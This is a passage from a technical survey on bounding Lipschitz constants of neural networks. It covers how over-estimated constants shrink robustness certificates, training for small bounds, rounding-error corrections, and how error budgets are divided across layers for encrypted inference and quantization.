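| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Euclidean | local | yes | a matrix and slope limits | cost linear in depth |
| Control recursion (Pauli and colleagues) | Euclidean | global | yes | a matrix, output to input | MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks |
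| LipMIP | $\ell_1$, $\ell_\infty$ | local | exact if finished, otherwise yes | all switches and entries in one program | 128 hidden neurons, small ball |
| LipBaB, ExLipBaB | any $\ell_p$ | both | exact if finished, otherwise yes | polyhedra and slope limits | one hidden layer of 32 neurons solved exactly (LipBaB) |

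## What does an over-estimated constant cost a robustness certificate?

Suppose a classifier assigns the input $x$ to class $c$. Let $m_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$ be its margin over a competing class $j$, and let $L_j$ be a Lipschitz constant of this margin on the ball of radius $R$ around $x$. For any $x'$ in the ball at distance $\delta$ from $x$,

$$m_j(x') \ge m_j(x) - L_j\,\delta.$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as $\delta < m_j(x)/L_j$. The prediction cannot change while every margin is positive, so the certified radius is

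$$r = \min\Big(R,\; \min_{j \ne c} \frac{m_j(x)}{L_j}\Big).$$

The class with the smallest margin does not always determine the radius. A class with a margin of 4 and a constant of 2 gives a distance of 2, while a class with a margin of 6 and a constant of 6 gives a distance of 1.

If a method over-estimates every $L_j$ by a factor of $k$, each ratio shrinks by that factor, and so does the certified radius unless $R$ was the smaller term. Benchmarks usually fix a radius $\varepsilon$ and count how many inputs a method can certify there. An input needs a margin above $kL_j\varepsilon$ instead of $L_j\varepsilon$, so the method can't certify inputs with margins between those two values.

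### Choosing the region

The certificate can't extend beyond $R$, however large the margin, because $L_j$ bounds slopes only inside the ball. A global constant removes this limit but is usually larger. With a local constant, a small region limits the certified radius before the margin is used up, and a large region raises the constant because it contains more linear pieces and more undecided neurons.

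The three-layer synthetic network of Shi and colleagues, with 64 neurons per hidden layer, shows both effects. Their constants limit the change in each score in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A margin is the difference of two scores, so it can change by at most twice as much, and the ratio becomes $m/(2L)$. For an assumed margin of 4, the earlier bounds give these radii:

| Region radius $R$ | $m/(2L)$, RecurJac | Certified | $m/(2L)$, branch and bound | Certified |
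|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.129 | 0.010 | 0.129 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.123 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

At $R = 0.1$, RecurJac's constant is 24% higher than the one from branch and bound, but the cap on the certified radius removes almost all of the effect. At $R = 0.2$, the cap has no effect, and doubling the constant halves the radius.

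A region is completely certified if $2L(R)\,R < m$. The true constant $L(R)$ never falls as the region grows, so the left-hand side increases with $R$, and a bisection search can find the largest region that satisfies the inequality. Each trial needs a new forward and backward pass.

The constant for the larger region is also needed only for the outer part of the path. In the example, branch and bound shows that the margin falls by at most $2 \times 16.30 \times 0.1 = 3.26$ within distance 0.1, which leaves 0.74. Beyond 0.1, the larger constant of 32.70 applies and allows a further distance of $0.74/65.4 = 0.011$, so the certified radius is 0.111.

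### Radii for two image networks

The table uses the same formula to convert the bounds for the two MNIST networks of Shi and colleagues into certified radii, assuming a margin of 10 and a region large enough not to limit the radius.

| Method | Convolutional network: constant | Radius | Dense three-layer network: constant | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 80,240 | 0.00006 | 3,257 | 0.0015 |
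| RecurJac | 12,515 | 0.0004 | 1,091 | 0.0046 |
| Linear relaxation | 5,473 | 0.0009 | 688 | 0.0073 |
| With branch and bound | 5,459 | 0.0009 | 397 | 0.0126 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004. None of the radii for the convolutional network reach that, so the only 8-bit image they cover is the original. Linear relaxation improves on the product bound almost 15-fold, but the certificate is still useless in practice. The better bounds make a practical difference for the dense network, where the product bound covers less than one grey level and branch and bound covers a change of three grey levels in every pixel.

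The constants are averages, so the radii for individual images will differ. The radii are also still small, and without exact constants it is unclear how much of this comes from over-estimation and how much from real sensitivity.

### Bounding the margin directly

The factor of 2 assumes that the predicted class's score falls as fast as possible while the competing score rises as fast as possible, which is often impossible. If the two scores are $3h$ and $2h$ for the same hidden neuron $h$, the larger score changes by 3 per unit of $h$, and doubling gives a bound of 6 for the margin. But the margin is $3h - 2h = h$, so its constant with respect to $h$ is 1.

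To avoid this loss, the backward pass can start from the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix, $w_c - w_j$. For a 10-class problem this means nine rows per input instead of ten, so it takes no extra work. In the Euclidean norm, the product bound for the margin becomes

$$L_j \le \|w_c - w_j\|_2\, \|W_{n-1}\|_2 \cdots \|W_1\|_2,$$

which is never more than $\sqrt2$ times the product bound for the whole network and can be much smaller.

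### Bounding the output instead of its slope

A certificate only needs to show that the margin stays positive on the ball, and propagating bounds forward through the network can show this without bounding the slope. The forward bounds are often tighter, because a Lipschitz bound applies the steepest slope to the whole distance, even if the function is steep only in a small part of the region.

Take the earlier network with one input and two hidden layers, and treat its output as a margin. The output is 2.5 at $x = 0$ and never falls below 2.25 for any input. On the interval from $-1$ to $1$, the methods give these guarantees:

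| Method | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|
| Fast-Lip's constant of 2 | 0.5 |
| Interval propagation | 1 |
| True constant of 1 | 1.5 |
| CROWN | 1.5 |
| Actual minimum | 2.25 |

Subtracting 0.75 from the output would make the Fast-Lip certificate fail, while the others would still succeed. Even the exact Lipschitz constant does no better here than CROWN's linear bounds, which take little compute.

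Fast-Lip certified a larger $\ell_1$ radius than Fast-Lin in the MNIST test described earlier, so direct bounds aren't always better. A direct method must also repeat its forward pass for every input, whereas a global constant needs to be computed only once, and certifying each input then takes a subtraction and a comparison.

### Training for a small product bound

Global constants, and the product bound in particular, may be too loose to certify networks trained without regard to the bound, like those in these results. Training can change the weights so that even a simple bound becomes useful.

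In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), Leino, Wang and Fredrikson made the certificate part of training. The correct class's score has to exceed the score of each other class $j$ by more than $L_j\varepsilon$, where $L_j$ is computed from the norms of the current weight matrices. To meet this condition, the network has to separate the classes more widely relative to its product bound. Scaling up the scores doesn't help, because it increases the margins and the constants by the same factor.

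One way to do this is to tighten the bound without changing the function, as rescaling did in the earlier diagonal example. Kuang and colleagues argue that training with a penalty on the bound can find such improvements by itself, and that this explains why the product bound became tight in an experiment by Leino and colleagues. They prove this only for a simplified case, the earlier chain of matrices whose product is the identity.

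#### A penalty with an adjustable weight

Kuang and colleagues train with the objective

$$\text{loss} + \mu\,\hat K,$$

where $\hat K$ is the product bound. From time to time they multiply $\mu$ by $\hat K/L^*$, where $L^*$ is the largest bound they want to allow. The penalty therefore grows while the bound is above the target and shrinks while it is below.

They also replace the ReLU with a pair of functions, the cosine and the sine of each pre-activation. The squares of the derivatives, $-\sin z$ and $\cos z$, sum to 1, so the pair preserves the length of every small change and no neuron is ever inactive. This also avoids the problem that the product bound ignores biases. Since $\sin(z + b) = \sin b\cos z + \cos b\sin z$, the network can represent any shift through its weights, which the bound includes.

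On MNIST they set ten targets between 10 and 100, and their method reached the lowest training loss for the seven largest. Surprisingly, at loose targets, from about 60 upward, a ReLU network trained with the same penalty had a lower loss than Sandwich, an architecture that builds the LipSDP condition into its weights. At a target of 10, however, the ReLU network's loss was about ten times that of the best method (0.0033 compared with 0.0003). Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, so even the strictest bound had little effect on ordinary accuracy.

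A network with a lower loss can have a smaller certified radius. For an image with a small cross-entropy loss $\ell$, every margin is at least about $\ln(1/\ell)$, and in the Euclidean norm the margin's Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt2\,L^*$. At the target of 10, the best loss corresponds to a margin of about 8.1 and a radius of 0.57. At the target of 100, it corresponds to a margin of about 18.6 but a radius of only 0.13. These radii are rough estimates for a typical training image, because Kuang and colleagues report average losses and not certified accuracies.

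#### Layers with constant 1

Another approach fixes the constant of each layer at 1. An orthogonal matrix, for which $W^\top W = I$, preserves the Euclidean length of every vector, so any number of them multiply to a matrix of norm 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to obtain one from unconstrained numbers. The Cayley transform, for example, starts from a matrix $B$ with $B^\top = -B$ and computes

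$$\big(I + \tfrac12 B\big)\big(I - \tfrac12 B\big)^{-1},$$

which is always orthogonal. Training can then adjust $B$ freely.

A ReLU discards changes in neurons that are off, so the true constant of a network with orthogonal weights can be well below the product bound of 1. The absolute value has slope 1 or $-1$, so it preserves the length of small changes. If all weight matrices are square and orthogonal and every activation is an absolute value, the Jacobian is orthogonal on every linear piece, and the product bound is exact everywhere. The margin between two scores of such a network has a constant of at most $\sqrt2$, so the certified radius is at least the smallest margin divided by $\sqrt2$.

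Computing an inverse or a similar transformation at every training step is slow. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that most earlier models of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and that their gains levelled off quickly as they grew. LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal during training by multiplying each one by the matrix exponential of a small matrix $A$ with $A^\top = -A$. Because $A$ is small, a few terms of the power series are enough, often just $I + A + A^2/2$. The truncation leaves small errors, so after each pass through the data, LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

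Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves length only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to $1$ or $-1$. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and combines the channels with orthogonal matrices.

#### Fewer undecided neurons

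Training can also tighten local bounds by changing the activation functions. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, describe earlier work by Huang and colleagues (2021), who clip each ReLU's output at a trainable upper limit. The slope is zero above that limit, so a neuron whose whole pre-activation range lies above it is constant and contributes nothing to the local Jacobian, like a neuron that is always off.

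Linearity grafting replaces some undecided ReLUs with linear functions $\gamma z + \omega$, whose slope $\gamma$ and offset $\omega$ can be adjusted by training. The slope is then known exactly, because it is the same for all inputs. Han and Kim start from a network trained against adversarial attacks and choose neurons with a wide range and a large weight into the next layer, working from the output toward the input. Replacing these neurons' ReLUs changes what the network computes, so they then continue training. They report local Lipschitz constants similar to those of networks trained specifically for certification.

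One of their lemmas states that this replacement never increases the local Lipschitz constant if $\gamma$ is at most 1. This can't be true of the exact constant, because the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is zero, but replacing the second ReLU with $x/2$ gives slopes of $-1/2$ and $1/2$. The lemma does hold for an upper bound that lets each undecided slope vary between 0 and 1, provided $\gamma$ lies in that range and the later pre-activation ranges don't widen. Grafting can therefore tighten the computed bound even where it makes the function steeper.

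### Certified accuracy

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at a stated radius. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives recent figures for dense ReLU networks trained with the method of Leino and colleagues. The table compares global margin constants with DeepPoly, a linear relaxation method that bounds the output directly. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits; the first version has 62 classes and the second has 47. HIGGS is a particle-physics task, and its radius is in standardised units.

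| Data set | Euclidean radius | Accuracy | Certified, global constants | Certified, DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40% | 95.40% | 97.09% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10% | 79.54% | 49.43% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 83.07% | 75.37% | 74.46% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 83.59% | 71.25% | 54.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 41.26% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.91% | 62.69% | – |

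On three of the five image models, the simple global constants certify more than DeepPoly, even though DeepPoly has the easier task of certifying an $\ell_\infty$ box inside the Euclidean ball, which contains fewer perturbed images. This is probably because training keeps the weight norms small relative to the margins but does not specifically reduce the number of undecided neurons. The errors of a linear relaxation can then accumulate over many hidden layers, such as the eight to twelve in the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 models.

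On CIFAR-10, over-estimating the constants loses certificates for at most about 20% of the test images. The global constants certify 46.12%, counting misclassified images. Adversarial attacks succeed within the radius on at least 33.4%, which no valid method could certify. The remaining 20.5% are undecided, and a perfect method could certify at most those in addition.

The accuracy a network gives up for its certificate varies with the task, and is small on MNIST. The 57.74% on CIFAR-10 is far below good image classifiers, but this network is dense, and dense networks do poorly on photographs even with ordinary training. Hu and colleagues report that networks built for Lipschitz certificates often fail to fit even the training data of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and do much worse on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

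The largest models have begun to reduce this gap. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz models by up to 8% at a Euclidean radius of 1. They found that the gains did not level off as the models grew. They also reported the best ordinary and certified accuracy among the methods they compared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

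These radii are small by human standards. A change of Euclidean size 0.3 in an MNIST image could be a change of 0.3 in one pixel, or of about 0.011, less than three grey levels, in all 784 pixels. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of size 1 spread evenly over all values shifts each by less than one grey level.

### Rounding errors

All the certificates so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. Murray tested whether an over-estimated constant leaves enough room to absorb these rounding errors, using a certifier from earlier work with Tobler and Syed. The certifier computes in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness.

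Rounding can make a network's outputs differ by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the rounded network is not a Lipschitz function, and a larger constant cannot correct for this. A first search for false certificates, starting near the boundary between two classes, found 30 pairs of inputs for each of three image models. In each pair, the certificate covers both inputs, but the network classifies them differently when it runs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The radii were between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. In 16-bit arithmetic they were as large as 0.009.

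A second search, using actual test images, 8-bit pixel values and the models' standard radii, found no false certificate for the three ordinary models. Rounding errors could make a certificate false only if they exceeded both the unused part of the margin and the amount by which the constant over-estimates the change. The errors in these networks are far too small for that, but the search doesn't rule out a counterexample.

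This protection disappears if someone alters the model's parameters. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model and adjusted the output biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this leaves the network almost unchanged, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same because they don't depend on biases. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding the bias creates rounding errors that remain after it is cancelled. The altered model still classifies 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approves 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of them, the search found another image within the radius that the network classifies differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST (2.5% of the certified images) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true numbers may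 be higher.

#### The corrected check

Murray's solution keeps the constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding errors separately. Let $\hat m_j(x)$ be the margin that the computer obtains. The argument compares it with the computed margin at another point $x'$ in the ball:

1. The exact margin at $x$ is at least $\hat m_j(x) - E_{\text{centre}}$, where $E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds the rounding error at $x$.
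2. The exact margin at $x'$ is lower by at most $L_j\varepsilon$.
3. The computed margin at $x'$ is lower again by at most $E_{\text{ball}}$, which bounds the rounding error anywhere in the ball.

The input therefore passes if, for every competing class,

$$\hat m_j(x) - L_j\,\varepsilon - (E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0.$$

The method also checks that no number overflows. The constant $L_j$ can be global or local, as long as it is valid throughout the ball.

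The rounding terms come from a forward pass. At each layer, the bound on earlier rounding errors grows by a factor close to the norm of the weight matrix, and the layer adds new errors in proportion to the largest values it might receive. Those values are also bounded by multiplying layer norms, so the looseness of the product bound affects the rounding terms as well as $L_j$.

The computed norms must be true upper bounds, which the power method does not guarantee. Murray uses Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix $A$ with $A^\top A$. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest grows relative to the others. The square root of the sum of the squared entries is always an upper bound on the resulting matrix's norm, and after several steps it is very close. Taking one square root per step converts it to a bound for the original matrix. The calculation also tracks its rounding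 errors and adds them to the result.

#### What the correction costs

The table gives certified accuracy at the same radii as before, but for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. The third column uses a 64-bit run of the network to measure the rounding error at $x$ and the size of the values in each layer. These measurements replace some of the worst-case estimates. The DeepPoly figures account for only part of the rounding error, so a fully valid version could not give higher certified accuracy.

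| Data set | Corrected check | With 64-bit measurements | DeepPoly with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.17% | 95.31% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 78.47% | 79.08% | 17.49% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.54% | 75.01% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 68.33% | 70.06% | 0.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.96% | 27.52% | 3.00% |
| HIGGS | 59.13% | 61.97% | – |

The correction lowers certified accuracy by less than four percentage points on every model except CIFAR-10, where it falls from 35.95% to 16.96%. The EMNIST-ByClass model has the same architecture and loses less than one point, so network size doesn't explain the drop. CIFAR-10 images have much larger norms relative to the certified radius, with a ratio of about 207 compared with 35. Rounding errors grow with the size of the values, while $L_j\varepsilon$ grows with the radius, so the rounding terms take up a much larger part of the margin. The measurements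 recover more than half of the lost accuracy.

The corrected check takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, or up to about 16 with the measurements. The norms are computed once per model, which takes between 5 seconds and just over 3 minutes. The check rejects every false certificate found in the searches, and certifies nothing at the standard radii for the models with altered biases. Murray verified the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that runs the checks is a separate implementation without such a proof.

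In 16-bit arithmetic, neither this method nor DeepPoly certifies any input, because the bounds on the rounding errors exceed the margins. Large models often run at this precision to save time and memory. Many of the chips they run on multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which reduces the error. Murray expects that analyzing this mixed arithmetic could make certificates possible at low precision.

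## How is an error budget divided among the layers?

An error budget starts from the largest acceptable change in the output, written $d$ in this section, and determines how large an error each layer may introduce. The rounding check in the last section works in the opposite direction, starting from the hardware's errors and bounding their effect on the output. Engineers need an error budget when they reduce the memory or computation a network needs, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits.

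For a classifier, we can use the margins to choose $d$. If no score changes by more than $d$, every prediction with a margin above $2d$ stays the same.

### Replacing the layers one at a time

Let $f$ be the exact network and $\hat f$ the cheaper one, each with $n$ layers. Let $F_i$ be a hybrid that has the first $i$ layers of $\hat f$ and the remaining layers of $f$, so that $F_0 = f$ and $F_n = \hat f$. The total error is the sum of the changes from each hybrid to the next:

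$$f(x) - \hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(F_{i-1}(x) - F_i(x)\big).$$

The hybrids $F_{i-1}$ and $F_i$ differ only in layer $i$. Both use the cheaper version of the earlier layers, so layer $i$ receives the same vector in both. Suppose the exact and the cheaper version of layer $i$ turn this vector into outputs at most $e_i$ apart. The later layers are exact in both hybrids and enlarge the difference by at most $L_i$, the Lipschitz constant of the network's output with respect to the output of layer $i$. Therefore

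$$\|f(x) - \hat f(x)\| \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\, e_i .$$

An error in layer $i$ passes only through the layers after it, so $L_i$ must bound $S_i$. The backward pass computes this bound. For an error in the final output, $L_n = 1$.

The same argument works for single neurons. The constant of a neuron is the largest absolute value in its column of $S_i$. In the earlier network with one input and two hidden layers, the backward pass gave a constant of 1 for each of the four hidden neurons. If each neuron's output is wrong by at most $e$, the network's output is wrong by at most $4e$, so $d = 0.01$ allows $e = 0.0025$. The error reaches this bound at $x = -1$, where errors of $+e$ and $-e$ in the first hidden layer and $+e$ in both neurons of the second raise the output by exactly $4e$.

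The constants must hold at the values the hybrids produce, which can lie outside the exact network's pre-activation ranges. The order of replacement also matters. In *Divide and Conquer*, Elthakeb, Pilligundla and colleagues (2019) train the sections of a quantized network separately and prove a bound three times the same sum. Their proof passes two different vectors through a quantized layer. Rounding can make the layer's output jump, so they add twice its local error. Keeping the later layers exact, as above, avoids the factor of three. They also estimate each layer's constant from the largest ratio they observe, which is only a lower bound on the constant, so their numbers are not guaranteed bounds.

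"Backward error" has a different meaning in rounding analysis. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the smallest relative change to the weights and input that would make the network, evaluated in exact arithmetic, produce the output computed in floating point.

### The price of a small error

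LiGAR, Manino and colleagues' method for running a network on encrypted data, divides a budget among the ReLUs it replaces with polynomials. The user encrypts an image, a server evaluates the network on it without decrypting it, and the user decrypts the scores.

A polynomial can follow a ReLU closely only on a limited range, so LiGAR first needs the range $[l, u]$ of each pre-activation. The best straight line for an undecided neuron lies halfway between Fast-Lin's two parallel lines, and its largest error is

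$$C = \frac{|l|\,u}{2(u - l)}.$$

Manino and colleagues estimate the error of the best polynomial of degree $k$ as $C/k$. For the range $[-1, 1]$, $C$ is $1/4$, so the estimate for degree 2 is $1/8$. The best quadratic, $x^2/2 + x/2 + 1/16$, has an error of only $1/16$. The formula usually overestimates the error for degrees above 1, except where the range lies almost entirely on one side of zero. For a neuron that is always on or always off, $C$ is 0, because a straight line reproduces it exactly.

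A neuron with an error budget of $e_i$ therefore needs a polynomial of degree about $C_i/e_i$. LiGAR uses the sum of the degrees as the cost of running the encrypted network and solves

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i \frac{C_i}{e_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i L_i e_i \le d .$$

Increasing $e_i$ slightly saves $C_i/e_i^2$ per unit of local error and uses up $L_i$ of the output error. At the optimum, the saving per unit of output error must be the same for every neuron, since otherwise shifting some of the budget would lower the cost. This makes $e_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{C_i/L_i}$, and the constraint determines the scale:

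$$e_i = \frac{d\,\sqrt{C_i/L_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{C_j L_j}}, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{1}{d}\Big(\sum_j \sqrt{C_j L_j}\Big)^2 .$$

Halving the permitted output error halves every budget and doubles the cost.

### One bad constant affects every layer

Take two layers with $C = L = 1$ and a permitted output error of 0.01, and treat each layer as a single neuron. Suppose the backward pass overestimates the first layer's constant by a factor of 100.

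| | Correct constants | First constant 100 times too high | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of layer 1 | 0.005 | 0.000091 | 55 times smaller |
| Budget of layer 2 | 0.005 | 0.00091 | 5.5 times smaller |
| Cost | 400 | 12,100 | 30 times higher |

The second layer's budget also shrinks, even though its constant is correct, because the formula assigns ten elevenths of the permitted output error to the first layer, which appears to need it, and only the rest to the second. Together, the two budgets can actually change the output by at most 0.001, so nine tenths of the permitted error goes unused.

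The square root reduces the effect of a single bad constant, but if all the constants were 100 times too high, the cost would rise 100-fold. The earlier model, with the same over-estimation factor $c$ per layer, roughly estimates the cost for a deep network. Suppose there are six hidden layers, the true values of $C_iL_i$ are equal, and $c = 2$, so the first layer's constant is 32 times too high and the last one's is exact. The budgets then fall 16-fold in the first layer and 2.8-fold in the last, and the cost rises about 8-fold. With $c = 10$, the cost rises about 5,900-fold.

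Loose pre-activation ranges increase computation for the same reason: they raise $C_i$, and the total computation depends only on the products $C_iL_i$. Looseness from the forward pass therefore adds computation mainly in the late layers, while looseness from the backward pass adds it mainly in the early ones.

### How LiGAR refines its estimates

The pre-activation ranges and the constants are valid only for errors up to some assumed size. If LiGAR assumes large errors, the estimates become conservative. If it assumes small ones, it has to keep the budgets below them, which requires high-degree polynomials. It looks for a compromise by repeating these steps:

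1. Assume that each ReLU may be wrong by up to some cap. The first cap is deliberately large, 0.1 in the experiments.
2. For each sampled image, compute the pre-activation ranges with Fast-Lin, treating the errors as additional inputs.
3. Compute the sensitivity constants with a backward pass.
4. For each neuron, combine the ranges of all images into one range and keep the largest constant.
5. Divide the output error among the neurons, with no budget above its cap.
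6. Choose a new cap for each neuron, halfway between the largest budget it has received so far and the smallest cap that did not restrict it.

The method stops when the cost no longer falls noticeably and returns the lowest-cost division it found. Manino and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 30 rounds.

The caps change the allocation formula only slightly, because a neuron that would exceed its cap gets the cap and the others share what remains. In the two-layer example with correct constants, a cap of 0.002 on the first layer leaves 0.008 for the second, and the cost rises from 400 to 625. Every round gives a valid division, because no budget exceeds the error that the forward and backward passes allowed for, so further rounds only reduce the cost.

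This refinement removes over-estimation due to the assumed errors, but not over-estimation due to the input region, whose size the user fixes in advance. Manino and colleagues found that larger regions lead to smaller budgets, especially in the early layers. They attribute this to the over-estimated constants there, which grow toward the input in their curves discussed earlier. Changing the permitted output error scaled the budgets in proportion, as expected from the formula.

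### Observed errors

Manino and colleagues tested LiGAR on the MNIST network described earlier, with a permitted output error of 0.01. They state that the largest observed error was at least two orders of magnitude below this guarantee. Their figures support the claim for only two of the four region sizes.

| Radius of the balls | Largest error, sampled images | Guarantee ÷ error | Largest error, test images | Guarantee ÷ error |
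|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.64 \times 10^{-4}$ | 38 | $7.26 \times 10^{-4}$ | 14 |
| 0.001 | $4.90 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2,041 | $5.67 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1,764 |
| 0.01 | $3.36 \times 10^{-5}$ | 298 | $4.00 \times 10^{-5}$ | 250 |
| 0.1 | $1.26 \times 10^{-4}$ | 79 | $1.30 \times 10^{-4}$ | 77 |

The guarantee covers only the balls around the 1,000 sampled training images. At radius 0, each ball contains only the image itself, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the test errors in the first row. At the other radii, a new handwritten digit will rarely lie within 0.1 of a sampled one in every pixel. If a pre-activation leaves the range its polynomial covers, the error can grow quickly.

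Over-estimated constants explain only part of the gap. The bound adds the errors as if they all pushed the output in the same direction. At radius 0, 968 of the 1,536 neurons need a polynomial. If their errors contributed equally and had random signs, the total would typically be about $\sqrt{968} \approx 31$ times a single contribution instead of 968 times. Random signs alone could make the observed error about 31 times smaller than the guarantee, close to the factor of 38 in the table. The comparison is rough because the contributions are unequal and the table shows the largest error over many images.

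Random signs can't explain a factor of 2,000 at radius 0.001, so over-estimated constants probably matter there. But as the radius grows, the constants become looser while the gap shrinks. Manino and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that larger regions also widen the ranges in the late layers, which shifts more of the permitted error to neurons with fairly accurate constants.

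The errors in the table are artificial. Manino and colleagues added them to the ReLUs directly because existing software for finding the best polynomial becomes numerically unstable when the degree reaches the hundreds. They do not describe how they chose these errors. Their plots show the budgets on a scale from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. Even at $10^{-5}$, a ReLU with range $[-1, 1]$ would need a polynomial of degree 25,000 by LiGAR's formula. Other researchers avoid the instability by composing several low-degree polynomials. This also takes much less computation than a single polynomial of the same overall degree, because composing polynomials multiplies their degrees but only adds up the computation for each.

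Accuracy stayed at 98.0% on the sampled images and 96.9% on the test images at every radius. Manino and colleagues conclude that the very conservative results of worst-case methods are a major obstacle to using them for encrypted networks.

### Worst-case bounds for rounded weights

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished network to fewer bits without retraining it. If layer $i$ has rounded weights $W_i'$ and receives $h'_{i-1}$ from the rounded layers before it, its local error is at most $\|W_i - W_i'\|\,\|h'_{i-1}\|$. Using the product bound for the later layers gives

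$$\|f(x) - \hat f(x)\|_\infty \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|W_n\| \cdots \|W_{i+1}\| \;\|W_i - W_i'\|\;\|h'_{i-1}\|_\infty ,$$

where the norm of a matrix is its largest absolute row sum. Houache, Aujol and Traonmilin (2025), in *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks*, use this inequality to improve on a bound that Gonon and co-workers published in 2023. The older bound replaces every layer's norm by the largest one, $r$. For inputs between $-D$ and $D$ and a network whose widest layer has $m$ neurons, it is

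$$(D+1)\,m\,n^2\,r^{\,n-1}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|_\infty ,$$

where the last factor is the largest change in any single weight. The formula requires $r \ge 1$.

Houache and colleagues keep a separate norm for each layer. For convolutional networks, they also replace a layer's width, which can exceed a million, with the number of weights feeding a single output, which is a few thousand. They tested three well-known image classifiers after removing the normalization layers. The "average norm" in the table is a geometric mean of the layers' norms and plays the role of $r$ in the new bound.

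| Network | Layers | Largest norm | Average norm | New bound is smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 18 | 84 | 44 | $10^{8}$ |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 108 | 37 | $10^{27}$ |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 101 | 9 | $10^{56}$ |

The new bound is an improvement, but it is still far too loose to be a usable guarantee. It is about $10^{32}$ for ResNet18 and $10^{53}$ for MobileNetV2, while the largest errors observed at the output are around $10^3$. Each additional bit per weight halves the bound, so ResNet18 would need about 106 more bits per weight to reduce it to 1.

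The bound also doesn't account for how errors combine. Houache and colleagues always rounded the weights down in one set of experiments and rounded them to the nearest available value in another. Rounding to the nearest value reached the original accuracy with about four fewer bits on average. But it only halves the largest possible error per weight, so the bound explains one of those four bits. The other three probably arise because errors of both signs partly cancel, while the same-sign errors from rounding down can accumulate.

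The path-metric of Gonon and colleagues, described earlier, is easy to compute only if rounding moves all the weights toward zero or all of them away from it. Rounding to the nearest value does neither, so the difference between the two path norms is only a lower bound on the path-metric and can't serve as a guarantee.

*Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) bounds only the local errors. It analyses OPTQ, an algorithm that rounds a layer's weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. The paper bounds the resulting change in the layer's output on the calibration data, the sample of inputs that guides the rounding. This gives the $e_i$ in the sum, but bounding the change in the network's output also requires the $L_i$.

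### Dividing bits instead of degrees

The effect of a bad constant depends on how fast the required polynomial degree or number of bits grows with accuracy. The degree of LiGAR's polynomials is proportional to $1/e_i$, but each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error, so the number of bits grows only with $\log_2(1/e_i)$. The total number of bits is then smallest when each layer's share of the output error is proportional to its number of weights, regardless of $L_i$. Over-estimating one layer's constant 100-fold therefore adds $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits per weight in that layer and leaves the other layers' budgets unchanged.

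In practice, the memory is often fixed and the aim is to minimize the error. A bad estimate of one layer's constant then affects the other layers too. Suppose two layers have equal size and their errors contribute equally to the output. Over-estimating the first layer's constant 100-fold moves 3.3 bits per weight from the second layer to the first. The first layer's contribution falls to a tenth and the second's rises tenfold, so the total error is about five times as large.

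Backward estimates worsen toward the input, so using them under a fixed memory limit would assign too many bits to the early layers. An overestimate by the same factor in every layer would not change the division.

### Measured sensitivities

Instead of bounding the sensitivities, one can measure errors on a sample of inputs. Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026), in *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, start from the same two sources of error. If $\Delta_i$ is the error after layer $i$, then, leaving out the activation functions,

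$$\Delta_i = W_i\,\Delta_{i-1} + (W_i - W_i')\,h'_{i-1}.$$

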